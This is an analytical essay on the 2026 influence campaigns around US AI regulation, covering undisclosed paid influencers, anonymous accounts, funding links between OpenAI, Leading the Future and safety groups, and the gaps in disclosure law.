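The industry's closest equivalent is Build American AI. Axios' *AI industry-backed group to spend millions pushing regulation agenda* (2025) describes it as an offshoot of Leading the Future, a super PAC that supports and opposes candidates. Build American AI buys ads about issues instead and pushes for federal rather than state regulation of AI.

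It also pays creators. The journalist Taylor Lorenz learned of the campaign when SM4, the marketing agency running it, invited her to take part. Her May 2026 WIRED report, *A Dark-Money Campaign Is Paying Influencers to Frame Chinese AI*, describes offers of $5,000 for a single TikTok video. In the first phase, lifestyle influencers praised American AI. In the second, creators were to warn about China, and Build American AI supplied sample lines in the voice of a parent who had "just learned" that China might get their children's data.

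The campaign is well documented. An SM4 employee described its goals to Lorenz, several other creators confirmed receiving similar offers, and Leading the Future's spokesman defended the campaign rather than denying it.

Melissa Strahle, who has 1.4 million Instagram followers, labelled her video as an advertisement but didn't say who had paid for it. The omission matters more if the audience would distrust the sponsor. The Tech Oversight Project's *OpenAI, Palantir, Andreessen Horowitz-Funded Dark Money Network Pushed Deceptive, Unethical Influencer Ad* (2026), a press release from an advocacy group, notes that the campaign's vendors sought out "left-of-center" influencers. Many of those influencers' followers would presumably be wary of a message from a group with ties to venture capitalists who support Trump.

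Build American AI has also advertised for supporters. It calls the more than 500,000 people on its list "grassroots" advocates, but Transformer's *How to buy an AI ‘grassroots’ movement* used Google and Meta data to show that it had spent $500,000 to $600,000 on advertisements asking people for their contact details. Those advertisements had drawn 10 to 12 million views by early March, at about five cents per view. If they brought in all 500,000 people, each name cost a little over a dollar.

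Some of those people may have misunderstood what they were joining. The group ran an advertisement with the line "Congress must act now", but its template letter to legislators was a request to clear away unnecessary regulation. Brad Carson, co-leader of the rival group Public First Action, called the list "vaporware". But such a list can be useful even if few people on it ever do anything. Stand With Crypto, which the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase created, had used its members to present light regulation as something ordinary voters wanted, and politicians found that harder to dismiss than a request from a few executives.

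Public First Action presents its work as a fight against "Big Tech", but when Transformer checked, its only disclosed donor was Anthropic, then worth $380 billion.

### How close OpenAI is to Build American AI

Critics often describe Leading the Future as OpenAI's super PAC. When the group launched, Fortune (2025) reported that the backers of its $100 million network included OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz. Brockman and his wife have since given $25 million. Federal records show that Leading the Future had given $500,000 to Build American AI by the end of 2025. The law doesn't require Build American AI to name its other donors.

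OpenAI says it has no part in this. In a statement on 1 June 2026, covered by Gizmodo, it said that it had never donated to a super PAC and that employees who give money speak for themselves. But a month earlier Nathan Leamer, who runs Build American AI, had texted a reporter that four entities funded his project and that "OpenAI is just one of them". Transformer's *OpenAI isn’t being consistently candid about Leading the Future* published the message along with denials from both organisations. OpenAI also said that the Brockmans had not donated to Build American AI. That could be true even if some of their money reached the group through the super PAC.

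Leamer was in a good position to know who paid, but he may have used "OpenAI" as shorthand for its president, Greg Brockman. The records show that Brockman's money went to the super PAC, which paid Build American AI. Whether OpenAI paid directly is disputed, and only Build American AI's private accounts could settle it.

Some evidence also suggests influence without payment. Chris Lehane, OpenAI's head of global affairs, advised Leading the Future when it was starting up, though he says he is no longer involved. After OpenAI endorsed Illinois's AI safety bill in 2026, Build American AI endorsed it too. Leading the Future also backed New York's RAISE Act, after spending millions opposing its sponsor, Alex Bores. Both groups might have been following OpenAI or responding to polls.

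### Anonymous accounts and the offer to Sabine Hossenfelder

In 2026, Lorenz and Tyler Johnston of the Midas Project linked Build American AI to two anonymous accounts on X. "Doomers are dumb" mocked people who worry about AI, while "John Doomer" posed as one of them. According to the newsletter Obsolete, John Doomer claimed that an AI apocalypse was less than 12 months away and boasted of mailing dryer lint to technology companies to damage their data centres' cooling. Two weeks before an attack on Sam Altman, the account posted a picture of an assault rifle.

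Build American AI then admitted that one of its outside vendors was behind several of the anonymous accounts, so the link to the vendor is almost certain. The admission doesn't establish that anyone at Build American AI approved the posts, or why they were made. The vendor may have wanted to make advocates look dangerous, or just to start arguments and gain followers. The Tech Oversight Project's *Leading the Future Funding False-Flag Calls for Violence, Zombie Preemption Reemerges* goes further and says that people affiliated with the super PAC did almost all the amplifying.

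Leading the Future had blamed a vendor before, when Johnston reported in April on the news site whose AI-written articles attacked the industry's critics. The super PAC said that a vendor had used the site without its knowledge and that it had ended the arrangement. This confirms that somebody working for the super PAC used the site, which Johnston's evidence had not established, but it doesn't show that the super PAC paid for the articles.

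The John Doomer account also complicates the best-known accusation against the safety side. On 6 September, *I Was Offered Money to Tell You AI Will Kill Us* (Worrall, 2026) drew attention to Sabine Hossenfelder's report that a lobbying firm had offered her money for a scripted video about AI destroying humanity.

Nobody has publicly identified the firm's client. The alarming script suggests a group that wants people to fear extinction, and several such groups pay for videos, including ControlAI, which sponsors established creators. But that evidence is weaker than it would otherwise be, because an industry group's vendor had already been running a fake alarmist account. Hossenfelder is the only source for the story, though she had little to gain by inventing a client she couldn't name. The offer she describes would fail all three tests, because the sponsor was secret, somebody else wrote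 the script, and the audience could not have learned who was behind it.

### How Model Republic traced the Urban Legend links

In an investigation for Model Republic, Philip Dowdell concluded that more than 80 influencers on X had "likely" taken money to promote articles. He traced their posts to Urban Legend, a right-wing influencer marketing firm, and found that at least two dozen of the firm's campaigns concerned AI.

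The evidence is in these influencers' shortened links, which usually take a reader first to mycreator.studio, at an address containing a code for the creator and the campaign. That address then forwards the reader to the article so quickly that few people would notice. Websites routinely count clicks, but here an intermediary counted them, as a firm would if it had to pay each creator for results.

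Two facts tie mycreator.studio to Urban Legend. First, many of the links end in a tag that names "urban_legend" as the source of the visitor, and any link that names another source also names Urban Legend. Second, in 2022 *WIRED* identified a web domain that Urban Legend used, and links from that domain had been passing through mycreator.studio since 2021, including links from a creator who confirmed having a contract with the firm.

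The evidence of payment is good but less direct. In archived terms from December 2023, Urban Legend promises creators fees for "conversions", such as a click, a sign-up or a donation. One influencer who had shared over a hundred of the tracked links also posted a referral link to the firm, inviting followers to become paid influencers. This doesn't prove that any particular person was paid for a particular post, which is why Dowdell wrote "likely". Udinmwen (2026) dropped that qualification from the headline of his news article, *Influencers were paid to back Donald Trump's Nvidia AI chip export*. He put the influencers' combined following at 14 million, though many people probably follow several of them.

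The evidence is weakest on who paid for the campaigns. One post disclosed that it was an advertisement and named Build American AI. Several campaigns promoted articles by an adviser to Innovation Council Action, a group linked to David Sacks, who advises President Trump on AI. Others promoted Nvidia's chip sales to China. Nvidia benefited from those, but that doesn't show it paid for them. Some of the most common messages attacked OpenAI and Anthropic as "woke", so the sponsors can't all have been working for the same companies.

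Some of the articles that undisclosed paid posts linked to may also have been paid for. *Trending Politics* published five articles for these campaigns and filed four of them as sponsored. *Upward News*, which sells what it calls native editorial advertisements, ran an unsigned piece praising the chip sales, and Urban Legend created its first link to the piece within two and a half hours.

Other investigations by the same outlet rely on thinner evidence. Johnston's *Another AI bill, another suspiciously coordinated influencer campaign* points to similar wording. More than a dozen conservative accounts attacked a bill called the AI OVERWATCH Act within 27 hours, and two of them made the same typing error. A similar burst of posts later attacked a Florida bill on data centres. Independent writers don't often make the same typo, so somebody probably supplied the text, but the accounts' owners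 may have posted it without being paid. Model Republic's *Hundreds of fake accounts defended Jensen Huang and attacked lawmakers* traces another network, which promoted Nvidia, to an Israeli influence operation that claims to have closed, but identifying who ran the accounts would not show who hired them.

### The attacks on safety advocates in September

After Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic on 8 September 2026, posts attacking AI safety advocates multiplied on X. In *Who is behind the AI safety backlash?*, Johnston (2026) used keyword searches and AI tools to collect more than 10,000 posts and sort them into nine lines of attack. Some posts called effective altruism a "doomer cult", some tied AI safety to the "woke left", and others argued that existing liability laws make regulation unnecessary. All nine lines of attack spiked just after Coxon's announcement. Johnston concluded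 that much of the backlash came from accounts connected with the White House, Andreessen Horowitz, Leading the Future and other industry-linked groups.

Johnston shows that people with a stake in the outcome were vocal, but not that anyone directed them. Critics of AI safety would have posted more during the year's biggest AI story anyway, just as its supporters did. He also picked his accounts because they were making these attacks, so his sample can't show what share of all such criticism came from people with industry ties. He does report heavy posting by commentators with no known ties, including a few on the left who consider talk of extinction industry hype. Readers can also take into account the interests of a venture capital firm that posts under its own name, which they couldn't do with John Doomer.

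The evidence would be stronger if the connected accounts had posted the same phrases before independent critics did, or if their posting had increased much more sharply than that of accounts defending Coxon. Payment records or shared instructions would be stronger evidence still.

AI safety groups face the same accusation. In *How Effective Altruists Coordinated the AI Slowdown Narrative*, published in a conservative student newspaper at Stanford, Wang (2026) alleges a "premeditated effort" to win public support for a government-mandated slowdown. Wang describes a network of political committees, philanthropies, research nonprofits and advocacy groups. Such a network does exist, and a few donors fund much of it. But groups that share donors and beliefs tend to say the same things at the same time without being told to. Anyone who rejects that explanation for the safety groups must also reject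 it for Andreessen Horowitz's allies.

Some critics suspected that Coxon's post was part of an organised campaign. *Obsolete* replied that no such campaign could get 100 million views in a day, because if it could, the AI industry would have a better image. That's a fair point about scale, though organised early sharing can help a post that people would have liked anyway.

### What American law requires

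The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) polices deceptive advertising in the United States. Under its Endorsement Guides, people who promote a product must clearly disclose any "material connection" with the seller that their audience wouldn't expect and that could affect how much the audience trusts them. Payment, free products and a job with the company all count. The FTC can pursue both the advertiser and the endorser. Many people ignore the rule. In *Was your favorite music influencer paid to post that song?*, Gomez Sarmiento (2026) reported for NPR on influencers who promote songs for money without saying so.

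The FTC's authority covers commerce and mostly excludes political persuasion, some of which is covered by election law. A political committee that buys an online advertisement for or against a candidate generally has to say in the advertisement that it paid. But the Federal Election Commission has declined to require influencers to tell their followers when a campaign pays them to post. The campaign reports the payment, often only as a fee to a marketing agency. If a message is about an issue and names no candidate, the payment for it may not have to be reported.

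So a creator whom OpenAI pays to praise ChatGPT must disclose the payment. The law probably doesn't require the same creator to disclose a $5,000 payment from Build American AI for saying that America must beat China, although a regulator might argue that praise for American AI helps to sell it. Viewers also learn less from an "ad" label on a political message. A shampoo advertisement shows the sponsor's name on the bottle, but Strahle's followers could not tell from her video that the sponsor was a group with a legislative agenda.

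The gap in American disclosure law is just as useful to the safety side. If Hossenfelder had accepted the script, the law would probably not have required her or the lobbying firm to reveal the client.

Many creators seem willing to do paid political promotion without disclosing it. NewsGuard's *Pay to Say* (2026) describes a sting in which 35% of TikTok influencers agreed to promote midterm candidates without disclosing payment, although TikTok bans paid political content. NEWSGIRLS's *Political Influencers Are Lying to You. We Are Not* (2026) summarises two newspaper investigations from the same season. *The New York Times* found that campaigns were paying liberal creators, sometimes tens of thousands of dollars, while those creators praised the candidates. *The Washington Post* found that conservative influencers were defending the Pentagon's leadership without mentioning that they worked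 for the Pentagon.

Groups on either side of the AI debate could close the disclosure gap themselves by requiring creators, in every contract, to name them at the start of the video. This might make the videos less persuasive, but it would have no other drawback for the groups.

### TBPN and OpenAI's money for journalism

AI companies can also buy media outlets. In April 2026 OpenAI acquired TBPN, a daily live show about technology and business hosted by John Coogan and Jordi Hays, and promised that the show would keep its editorial independence. The purchase was public, so regular viewers can take the owner into account. But an owner has more power than a donor, since it sets the budget and can replace the staff. OpenAI also placed the show in the organisation run by Lehane, whose job is to win political arguments for the company.

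Several stories in the months after the sale were good tests of the promise. In May, *WIRED* reported on Build American AI's influencers, and OpenAI employees confronted Lehane about the company's links to Leading the Future. The admission about anonymous accounts came in June. Nobody appears to have compared how much time TBPN gave each of these stories with how it treated bad news about Anthropic. Such a comparison would need to include episodes from before the sale, because the hosts were already friendly to the industry and gentle interviews alone would not show that OpenAI had changed anything.

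OpenAI has also funded journalism it doesn't own. In 2023 it gave $5 million, plus up to $5 million in credits for its own software, to the American Journalism Project, which supports local nonprofit newsrooms. It joined Microsoft in the $10 million Lenfest programme for AI in local news, which also combined cash and credits. In 2025 it agreed to pay for Axios newsrooms in four more cities.

OpenAI's grants mostly support local news and newsrooms' use of AI, so they have less influence on which AI stories get written than the Tarbell Center's grants, which pay for reporting about AI. OpenAI's money still gives editors a reason to stay on good terms with a company they cover, and credits make newsrooms more dependent on its products.

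Some evidence suggests that money from AI companies hasn't silenced the outlets that receive it. After taking OpenAI's money, Axios reported the launch of Build American AI, and in July 2026 its *Pro-AI super PAC keeps $31M ready for the midterms* (2026) examined the super PAC's finances. *WIRED* exposed the influencer payments even though its owner, Condé Nast, licenses articles to OpenAI. But as with Tarbell's fellows, published stories can't show what editors chose not to cover. Readers of Axios should get the same note about its funding that OpenAI wanted from NBC.

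### What each side spends

The available totals count different things. Some are pledges, some are gifts already received, and some are actual spending.

| Group | Amount | What it counts |
|---|---|---|
| Leading the Future | $140 million | Gifts and pledges, by the group's own count, April 2026 |
| Leading the Future and its affiliated super PACs | Over $18 million | Campaign advertisements by June 2026 |
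| Leading the Future and Build American AI | $10 million | A 2025 campaign for federal law to override state AI laws |
| Build American AI | $500,000 to $600,000 | Advertisements for sign-ups by March 2026 |
| Public First Action | $20 million | Anthropic's gift |
| Future of Life Institute | Up to $8 million | Protect What's Human |
| Future of Life Institute | $1.2 million a year | Planned grants to creators |

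Leading the Future's total is smaller if pledges are excluded. Citation Needed, a project that tracks political money, reports that Leading the Future's network of political committees has raised $75.1 million this election cycle. Even so, the industry began with far more election money than its opponents. Pixel Envy's *The Proxy Battle Over A.I. Policy Is Brewing* reports that Public First Action aims to raise at least $50 million, less than Leading the Future had when it launched.

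That advantage had narrowed by the autumn. Leading the Future still held $31.5 million at midyear, after moving $20 million to its affiliates. But *Leading the Future stumbles as pro-safety PACs gain ground* (Hashim and Irwin, 2026) found that the PAC reported no new donations in the third quarter, while safety groups had become a major source of campaign money.

The two sides appear much closer in their spending on issue advertising. The industry's $10 million campaign against state laws was only slightly larger than the most that Protect What's Human planned to spend. Neither Build American AI nor Urban Legend's clients have published what they spent on paid creators, so the same comparison isn't possible there. Build American AI was offering $5,000 per TikTok video, and at that rate the Future of Life Institute's planned budget for a year of creator grants would pay for 240 videos.

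The comparison also depends on how Anthropic's $20 million is classified. It counts towards the safety side in a contest over regulation, but it comes from an AI company that would be subject to any rules the money helps to pass.
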